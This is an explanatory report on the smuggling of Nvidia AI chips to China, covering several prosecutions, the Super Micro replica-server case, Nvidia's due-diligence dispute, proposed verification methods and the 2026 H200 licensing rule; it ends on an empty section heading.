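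Hao Global should have been fairly easy to catch. It had almost no assets but was ordering $160 million of chips, and asking for its accounts or visiting its supposed customer might have exposed it. In Lenovo's defense, BIS published its list of warning signs for AI chips only in May 2025, seven months after the first sale, although sellers already had a general duty to follow up suspicious circumstances. Lenovo says it has a rigorous compliance program and cooperated fully with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that the question is whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence.

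### Why domestic sales get less attention

Lenovo described its deal with Hao Global as "a standard U.S. domestic sale". Such a sale normally needs no license, and the seller does not have to file an export declaration. Federal law requires a declaration for exports worth $2,500 or more, and for any export that needs a license. But if the customer collects the servers and exports them later, the customer or its shipping agent files it.

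Lenovo and customs each held only part of the evidence. Lenovo knew it had sold Nvidia chips to a company in Houston, and customs officers later received declarations for adapters going to Canada. An official who had seen both Lenovo's invoice and the declaration might have recognized the fraud, but no one had a routine reason to compare them.

American smuggling law also covers anyone who sells goods domestically knowing that the buyer intends to export them illegally. Again, it is hard to prove that the seller knew.

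The license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company doesn't apply inside the United States either. In November 2026 a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had acquired advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A seller could have followed the export rules for the first sale and still not known where the chips went when the buyer leased or resold them.

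The Janford Realtor case, from November 2025, also began with purchases inside the United States. Prosecutors accuse four men of using the company, based in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The group allegedly exported 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and the other of 50 H200 chips. The men allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. The most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison.

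One of the accused, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to the indictment as reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025). If the charges are true, the person best placed to ask why Janford, a realtor, needed AI chips was helping it. Passing declarations up the supply chain cannot solve this problem unless someone further up checks the final customer directly.

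Prosecutors allege a far larger operation in the Earthmade case. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. A three-count indictment accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The shipments allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reported, and went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). If those dates are right, the arrest came about two years after the last shipments.

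### How many chips get through

Nobody has an exact count of the chips smuggled to China. Prosecutions can give a rough lower bound, though most of the allegations behind it are still untested. Where prosecutors gave only a dollar value, the table converts it into a number of chips. The conversion for servers is based on the price in the Thai purchase order (232 servers for $61,788,560, or about $266,000 each) and an assumed eight chips per server.

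| Case | What reportedly or allegedly went to China | Approximate number of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global | Chips worth about $50 million | 2,200 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips | 400 |
| Earthmade | Servers worth more than $300 million | 9,000 |
| Super Micro co-founder | Up to $2.5 billion worth of servers | 75,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 12,000 chips. The last row raises the total to roughly 87,000, so more than four fifths of the chips come from one disputed case. In that case, the Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers as a front. This row is the least certain because not all of those servers necessarily reached China, and because newer models cost more, so the same money would have bought fewer chips.

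There are almost certainly more schemes than prosecutors have proven, since they see only those that somebody discovers. Two of the investigations depended on outside information, an anonymous email in the Thai case and a report about pallets in the Gatekeeper case. Some of the Gatekeeper pallets came from a seller in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many more such schemes there are, given that this one ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls smuggling of the most advanced chips "widespread". CyberScoop quotes him as adding that BIS is chronically short of resources and that a single shipment of such chips has cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget.

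Gerut reported in 2026 that Congress had given BIS an extra $44 million to fight illegal technology exports, and that the Trump administration had asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce. More investigators would probably mean more prosecutions, so a rise in the number of cases would be weak evidence that smuggling itself had increased.

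How much the smuggled chips matter depends on who uses them. Heim thinks schemes the size of Hao Global's are too small to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that companies need to develop the most advanced models. But he points out that research institutes and military users often run simulations on much smaller clusters. Nvidia says the Chinese military doesn't need its products because China has more than enough domestic chips for military purposes.

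### The dispute over Nvidia's due diligence

Nvidia argues that its checks work and that smuggled chips are of little use. After the charges in the Thai case, it told CRN that the would-be smugglers had "failed to clear our diligence process and did not receive GPUs from us". It also says diversion is "a recipe for failure" because it gives no service or support for diverted systems.

The Thai case supports the first claim. Nvidia reviewed a $170 million order and helped stop it after failing to verify the customer. But Nvidia can only stop orders it sees. As Grunewald pointed out, even if Nvidia did perfect due diligence, its chips could still be diverted because a server builder failed to do the same.

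The second claim is harder to accept. In the Gatekeeper case, the buyers sent people to check that every box was there, then paid a supposed thief $1 million to get their chips back. They evidently expected to be able to use the chips, or at least sell them, without Nvidia's help. Lack of support may well hurt the operator of a huge data center more than it hurts a laboratory with a few dozen servers.

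American officials have become less patient with these arguments. By October 2026, some had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Congress then took up the issue, focusing on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips. Lawmakers also asked about an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not a relative of his and whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

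On December 1, 2026, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours. Gioino (2026), in *Troubling and potentially telling*, reports that Huang denied in his prepared statement that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. Huang added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

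The admission was a change of position for Huang. He had for years expressed certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, as CBS News recalled in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). The admission was less damaging than it sounded, because diversion in general was no longer seriously in doubt after Hsu's guilty plea more than a year earlier, and because Huang did not concede that Nvidia had known about it at the time.

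Huang's answers about Megaspeed may matter more. The committee's Republican majority said that he did not know or could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on the company, how many chips Nvidia had sold to it or why the sales had stopped. Megaspeed was by then at the center of a national security investigation, so his lack of knowledge is harder to explain than it would be for an ordinary customer. He had also just told the committees that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws. Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness* that the House Republican chair accused him of "willful blindness". The phrase matters because deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge under the export rules.

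Nvidia replies that the government never formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter, the notice that sales to a particular customer require a license. Nvidia says it voluntarily blocked further sales in June 2025, but Commerce Department investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, so the decision is weak evidence that Nvidia's own checks had found a problem.

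Gioino notes that Huang can defend himself more easily if officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 without formally warning Nvidia. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. Scott had already ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. He also requested a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had issued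 since January 2025, which should show whether officials had formally warned Nvidia.

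## Staged inspections in Southeast Asia and Taiwan

A seller or official who doubts a certificate can visit the address on it. Before a sale, the visitor can check that the building has enough room and power for the servers, and after delivery, the visitor can look for the servers. In two prosecutions from 2026, the accused allegedly staged what the visitors saw. In the Southeast Asian case, they allegedly showed non-working replicas of servers to Super Micro's auditors and then to US officials. In Taiwan, an Nvidia manager allegedly took colleagues to a data center where the supposed customer had rented far too little space.

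### The servers sold to Company-1

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, which is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

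The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user so that the orders would pass Super Micro's internal approval.

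Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If those servers cost about as much as the ones in the Thai purchase order, that is roughly 1,900 servers.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The staff had apparently asked where Company-1 could be keeping so many servers. Liaw and Chang, two senior colleagues, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also said to have arranged a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access together with Company-1's executives, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center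 capacity.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replica servers for inspection at Company-1's storage sites after the real ones had left for China. In December the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, and some of the same replicas were there. Sun and another broker had allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and had packed them in Super Micro's boxes. Sun also made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

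The warehouse was a reason for suspicion. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and a server earns nothing while it sits in a box. A company might have an innocent reason to store new servers for months, such as a delay in building its data center, but somebody should then have asked to see the building site. A warehouse also makes it easier to pass off fake servers as real, because nobody expects a boxed server to be running.

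### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say what had first exposed the scheme or whether the December visit had fooled the Commerce officer. They filed the indictment about three months after the visit, so the officer may well have had doubts, or investigators may already have been watching Company-1. The Justice Department published stills from surveillance footage of the replicas being prepared, but investigators could have obtained the footage before or after the visit.

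In 2024, after the accounting firm EY abruptly resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member led an earlier investigation of 11 export transactions. It found no sign that anyone at the company knew of diverted products or had tried to get around export controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time, according to dates in the court records.

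Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, in a deal with prosecutors. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the government and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. The plea establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment, because a defendant who pleads guilty admits the elements of the offense rather than each allegation. It also doesn't prove anything against Liaw, whose role a jury will have to judge.

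Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents material to the defense (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial is due to start six months earlier, so Sun could testify before he is sentenced, if he has agreed to.

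Super Micro presents itself as a victim. In August 2026 it announced that a second investigation, led by independent directors, had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had nonetheless dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here". US authorities are still investigating. The grand jury's subpoena also covers Super Micro's compliance program and internal controls, and the company has received subpoenas and inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

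### The data center audit in Taiwan

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. One of the nine was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports.

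The accused worked at almost every point in the supply chain. Focus Taiwan lists two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, a project manager at the data center operator Chief Telecom, the head of a customs clearance firm, and the head of a trading company. Prosecutors also charged staff of Flying Tiger Technology, the supposed end user.

Super Micro's Taiwan branch required buyers to pass checks by its own staff and Nvidia's, including an in-person audit for orders of eight or more servers, The Next Web (2026) reported. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager and one of the Super Micro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center for this audit. The two allegedly concealed that Flying Tiger had leased far too little space there for the servers. After the manager reported the inspection as complete, Super Micro approved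 the sale of all 130 servers in three phases, according to *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026).

Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong (PBS, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*). Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56 before they left Taiwan (何 2026, *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*). The accused had allegedly used forged documents to try to show that all 130 servers were installed in Taiwan.

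The criminal case began by accident, growing out of a coast guard drug investigation, according to *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The broadcaster puts the illicit profit at more than NT$600 million (roughly $20 million). That is about $250,000 for each server that reached China.

Unlike the visits to Company-1's warehouse, the Keelung audit took place before delivery, so there were no servers to count, and the auditors had to judge whether the customer had somewhere to put them. They seem to have looked at a real data center. To find the problem, they would have had to ask someone other than the people leading the tour how much of it Flying Tiger had rented. Even asking the data center operator might not have been enough, because an employee of a data center operator was among the accused.

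Flying Tiger's line of business was another clue, and an easier one to check. Focus Taiwan describes the company as a server sales company. Such a company may have its own use for 130 of the most powerful servers, but resale is the more obvious explanation.

### Why Taiwan charged forgery and breach of trust

Breaking US export rules is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight of the nine with forging documents and with breach of trust, meaning that they allegedly betrayed a person or company whose interests they were supposed to serve. The Korea Times (2026) reported that three defendants also face embezzlement charges and that prosecutors want sentences of up to five years for seven defendants. PBS says they want the five-year maximum for four. In New York, the export conspiracy charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison.

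These charges fit the case quite well because the accused allegedly lied to their own employers to get the sale approved. They would fit much less well if an employer had taken part. A Taiwanese company that knowingly sold servers to China with accurate paperwork might not have betrayed anyone or forged anything. It would still be breaking US law, but the US government would have to bring the case itself. Mills reports that the indictment has increased pressure on Taiwanese lawmakers to make such exports a crime.

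Nvidia and Super Micro both say they are cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities, and neither faces charges there. Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. Nvidia reportedly responded to the scrutiny by cutting more than half of the customers from its approved list in Asia. That should leave it fewer buyers to check, though it wouldn't help much if the problem was the person doing the checks.

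### What BIS can afford to inspect

BIS can't afford to visit every large buyer. The $450 million requested for 2027 would have to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as inspections, and it is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even this budget to close the gap, which they blame partly on BIS's outdated technology.

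They conclude that BIS should save its own visits for high-risk exports and rely on companies and private auditors for much of the rest. The table shows their ratings of four ways to check that servers are where the buyer said they would be.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the records | High |
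| Remote video inspection | An auditor watches through fixed cameras in the data center | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera through the building and follow an auditor's instructions | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner must send in particular chips at short notice | High |

"High" means that state-backed buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it.

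The top grade for on-site inspection looks generous after the Super Micro case, because an inspector who compares serial numbers with a list will accept a replica that carries the right sticker. The grade is easier to defend for the stricter visit that Avellar and Grunewald recommend. The company would name its representatives in advance, and the inspectors would check the representatives' credentials on arrival, examine the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

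### Switching the servers on

Testing whether a server runs is probably the most useful of these additions, because a working replica would need working chips. Avellar and Grunewald do not rate this test separately. For more certainty, the inspector can have a powered-on chip produce a cryptographic proof of its identity, called attestation, which is much harder to forge than a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and attestation to confirm the result.

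A server with eight advanced chips can draw around 10 kilowatts of electricity, so switching on a thousand of them in a warehouse is impractical. Testing a sample is enough, as long as the inspector rather than the host chooses the servers. If a share *s* of the servers is fake or missing and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one of these is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If a fifth of the servers are fake, 14 random picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If every server is fake, as may have been true in the warehouse, a single pick is enough. In the Keelung case, 74 of 130 servers went to China, and four random picks from the list would have had a chance of over 96 percent of exposing that. The number of picks needed depends mainly on the share of servers the customer has diverted, and hardly at all on how many the customer owns. To catch a customer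 who has sold off only 1 percent, the inspector would need about 300 picks for the same 95 percent chance.

A buyer could refuse the test by saying that its data center isn't finished. That would sometimes be true, and the inspector could agree to come back. But a buyer that can't run the servers it has and keeps ordering more should not receive them.

### Inspecting by video

Video would let an auditor check many more sites for the same money. Fixed cameras have a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands.

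Software can now generate a convincing live video of a data center that doesn't exist. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor control the encrypted video stream and ask staff for unscripted actions. They also propose that each camera hold a cryptographic certificate that proves which device the footage came from, and that each be in view of at least one other camera, so that any tampering would be filmed.

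In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor may ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular rack or show a random sample of serial numbers. This suits buildings without fixed cameras, but it depends on how much the auditor asks to see. A replica with a good label looks the same on video as the real server until somebody opens it or turns it on. A remote auditor also can't notice that the room is cooler and quieter than it should be. A "medium" rating therefore seems about right for walkthroughs.

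Fixed cameras may be slightly more useful than inspection visits. Cameras at Company-1's warehouse recorded the relabeling before the inspector arrived, which no visitor would have seen. Such footage helps only if someone outside the company can get it and has a reason to watch it.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn against relying on inspections alone, whether in person or by video. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. For chips, the equivalent would be combining visits with purchase records, information about who owns the buyer and electronic location checks.

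### Asking for a chip back

In a random return request, the owner sends chips out for inspection instead of hosting a visit. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there examine the chips and return them. If a chip doesn't arrive, BIS investigates or sends inspectors.

Company-1 would have struggled to meet such requests. It could fill a warehouse with replicas, but it allegedly no longer had the chips. Keeping a few real ones to show visitors wouldn't have helped, since it could not know which serial numbers BIS would choose. The calculation for testing servers also applies here, so about a dozen requests to a large buyer could reveal a diversion on the scale that prosecutors allege.

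Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners should be able to accept pulling chips out of working servers for inspection, because data centers already do this when chips fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while the original is away. I expect stronger objections from a company in the middle of a long training run, which may not want to stop for an inspection, but removing a few chips a year is a small burden in return for permission to buy thousands.

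The two-day deadline is a weaker point because it leaves enough time to fly a chip back from China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would show where the package started. The smuggler would also have to persuade a customer in China, repeatedly and at short notice, to find a particular chip and take it out of service. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognize a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

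BIS can only draw serial numbers at random if it has a list of them, so Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry that records who owns each chip. The registry can record the first sale without relying on an honest buyer. Super Micro knew which servers it had sold to Company-1 and could have reported the serial numbers whatever Company-1 planned to do with them. Later sales are harder to record, because a reseller abroad would have to report the new owner, and BIS would often need a foreign government's help to enforce this. But a company that sold its chips without reporting the sale would remain the registered owner, so BIS would still ask it to send in any chip selected for inspection.

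### Who pays the auditor

BIS does not currently accredit private auditors to check chip exports. Grunewald and a colleague, Onni Aarne, proposed such a system in March 2026. Auditors could review documents, visit data centers and direct walkthroughs by video, which would allow many more checks without a matching increase in government staff. They might also get in more easily, because a seller can require access for auditors in the sales contract, while a visit by US officials may need the host government's cooperation.

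In both cases, the people who allegedly corrupted the audits worked for companies that were making the sale. Outside auditors would address this weakness, because they have no sales target to meet and could lose their accreditation for passing a warehouse full of replicas.

An auditor that the exporter chooses and pays still has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. Prosecutors say that Chang and Company-1 found a "friendly" auditor. BIS could make that harder by assigning auditors itself, at the exporter's expense, and by occasionally sending its own inspectors to repeat an audit without warning.

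## Nvidia H200 sales to China on a promise of civilian use

In the smuggling cases, the accused allegedly lied because BIS would not have licensed the servers for China. Since January 2026, American companies have been able to apply to sell Chinese customers some of the same chips, including the H200, the newer of the two models that Hao Global bought. The buyer can give its real name and address, but the exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, which no test of a chip can show.

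President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would allow Nvidia H200 shipments to approved customers in China, according to Descartes, a company that sells export compliance software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. BIS had previously reviewed these license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case when the applicant meets a list of conditions.

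The rule covers chips below two limits. The first is 21,000 for total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 reaches 4,800. Nvidia's more advanced B200 is well over both limits.

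Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. As the rules are written, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur.

### Counting and testing the chips

The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that there is enough supply for American customers. The exports must not delay any US order for the company's advanced chips beyond normal lead times. Making the chips for China must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

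BIS can check the first part against order books and delivery dates. The second is harder to check because it depends on what the factory would have made instead. In November 2026 Nvidia had a backlog of demand for newer chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The backlog doesn't prove that H200s for China were delaying American orders, but BIS would need to see production plans to rule that out.

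The next condition caps exports of each product to China and Macau at 50 percent of what US customers have received for use in the United States. BIS measures both sides in total processing performance, but for a single model this gives the same result as counting chips. The count starts when the product first shipped to American customers and ends on the date of the application. The numbers in this example are invented:

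| | H200s delivered to US users since launch | Cap for China and Macau | Already exported there | Still allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First application | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| One year later | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |

In the year between the two applications, China received five times as many H200s as the United States without exceeding the cap. This could easily happen with an older chip, because American customers move on to newer models while their past purchases still count. The cap limits China's total stock of a given model but does not guarantee that American customers get most of Nvidia's current output.

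BIS can count licensed exports to China from export filings, but to count American sales it depends more on company records, because a domestic sale normally produces no filing. A chip counts toward the American total only if it is for use in the United States, so even this calculation relies partly on end-use declarations. If a seller believed a buyer like Alan Hao Hsu, who falsely named an American customer, the H200s that buyer smuggled to China would count toward the American total, and every two of them would allow one more licensed export to China. At the scale of the known cases, the effect would be tiny.

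Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. It can test a representative sample that it picks itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be under Chinese control, and may earn nothing from the deal except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

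The laboratory test is the strongest check in the rule. If an exporter tried to ship a better chip under the H200's name, a competent laboratory would notice, and BIS could have another laboratory repeat the test. Testing in the United States also means that chips made in Taiwan pass through American customs, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The laboratory could easily record serial numbers for later inspections, but the testing provisions don't require that.

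### What the buyer has to promise

BIS requires more proof of the quantity of chips than of their purpose. The applicant "shall supply evidence" that it meets the 50 percent cap, but it only "confirms" that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no party to the deal is on the Entity List and that no barred organization will get remote access to the chips.

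An exporter can check some of this by comparing names with the government's lists. It can't observe what the buyer will later run on the chips, so it has to ask the buyer and pass on the answer. Silicon Graphics was in much the same position when a Russian weapons laboratory said it would use the company's computers to model pollution.

The conditions on remote access address the risk that a Chinese cloud company might let an army laboratory use its chips over a network. The applicant must send BIS the recipient's description of its know-your-customer procedures and the list of remote end users. BIS can judge whether the procedures look thorough and can look up the names, but it can't tell from an application whether the recipient will follow the procedures once the chips arrive, or whether a listed customer is acting for somebody else. The applicant must also describe the physical security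 at the recipient's site, which helps prevent theft but not misuse by the owner.

If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify two further promises. The recipient may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model) to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS. It also may not give barred organizations remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The applicant must verify both promises "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice can mean asking the recipient whether it will comply.

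Read literally, the first promise would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of such a model for anyone to download, as Tencent and other Chinese companies have done with many of their models. A breach would be partly visible, because anyone can see that a company has published a model but not which chips it used for training. The second promise would require the company to keep military users away from a chatbot trained on H200s. It could turn away someone who registers with an army email address, but an officer with a private account looks like any other user.

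BIS predicted that the rule would bring in about 100 more license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies make such estimates largely as a formality, but 17 minutes is not enough to investigate who uses a Chinese cloud service.

### Civilian companies with military customers

The rule relies on an older definition of "military end user" in the EAR. The definition covers armed forces, national police and intelligence organizations, and anyone whose "actions or functions" are intended to support military end uses. It clearly covers an arms manufacturer, but it is less clear whether it covers a cloud company with millions of civilian customers and one army contract.

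US agencies differ in how they label such companies. In January 2025 the Defense Department put Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, on its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. The listing doesn't by itself prohibit exports, and in 2026 Tencent was among the first companies to receive licensed H200s.

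The Chinese government makes the distinction even harder to draw through "military-civil fusion", a policy of encouraging civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military, dated 2023 and 2024. The contract winners included many private companies and civilian universities as well as traditional state-owned arms manufacturers.

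Some military-linked buyers are easy to recognize. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university on the Entity List, had bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. A seller who knew the real buyer's name would have found it on the list.

A second Reuters report, from November 2024, is more troubling for the H200 rule. Researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, into a chatbot for military questions. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but the researchers could download the weights. A Chinese company could likewise truthfully declare a commercial use for its H200s, train a model on them and publish it, and the army could later adapt that model on a few other chips.

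ByteDance and Tencent need enormous amounts of computing power for videos, games, advertising and chatbots, which almost certainly account for most of what they run, so it would also be a mistake to assume that every chip in China serves the army. But a military user may need only a small share. One percent of a 10,000-chip delivery is 100 chips, which is negligible for ByteDance but enough for some military simulations. Even an inspector with access to usage records would have difficulty finding that military work if the company listed it under a harmless name.

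### Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business

One way to test a declaration is to check whether it fits the company that made it. In the process Avellar and Grunewald describe, the customer would state its line of business, the workloads it plans to run and where it will run them. An accredited auditor with local expertise would compare these answers with business registers, annual reports and financial statements, then send a standard form to BIS. To save effort, BIS could require this only for large orders, or for cloud customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter.

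The check works best when a company wants far more computing power than its business seems to need. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power, which an auditor might question in case it is working on biological weapons. An auditor making the same comparison would have had questions about Janford Realtor's chip orders.

Their low grade for this method means a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. A smuggler can set up a front company that claims to be a cloud provider or AI developer, or buy a company that really is one. They think the method works best in countries without a high risk of diversion, or as one check among several.

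The low grade is, if anything, too high for the largest Chinese buyers. ByteDance doesn't need a front company, because its real business justifies almost any order. The comparison might still be useful for a recently founded Chinese cloud company that suddenly wants 5,000 H200s, or for the customers on the list of remote users.

BIS would probably learn more by searching military contract notices. An auditor could check whether the buyer, its subsidiaries or its biggest cloud customers had sold AI systems to the armed forces. This would not show what a particular chip computes, and it would miss secret contracts. China could also stop publishing the notices. But outsiders can confirm a published military contract, whereas a line of business such as "cloud computing" is compatible with almost any use of the chips.

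### Inspecting H200s in China

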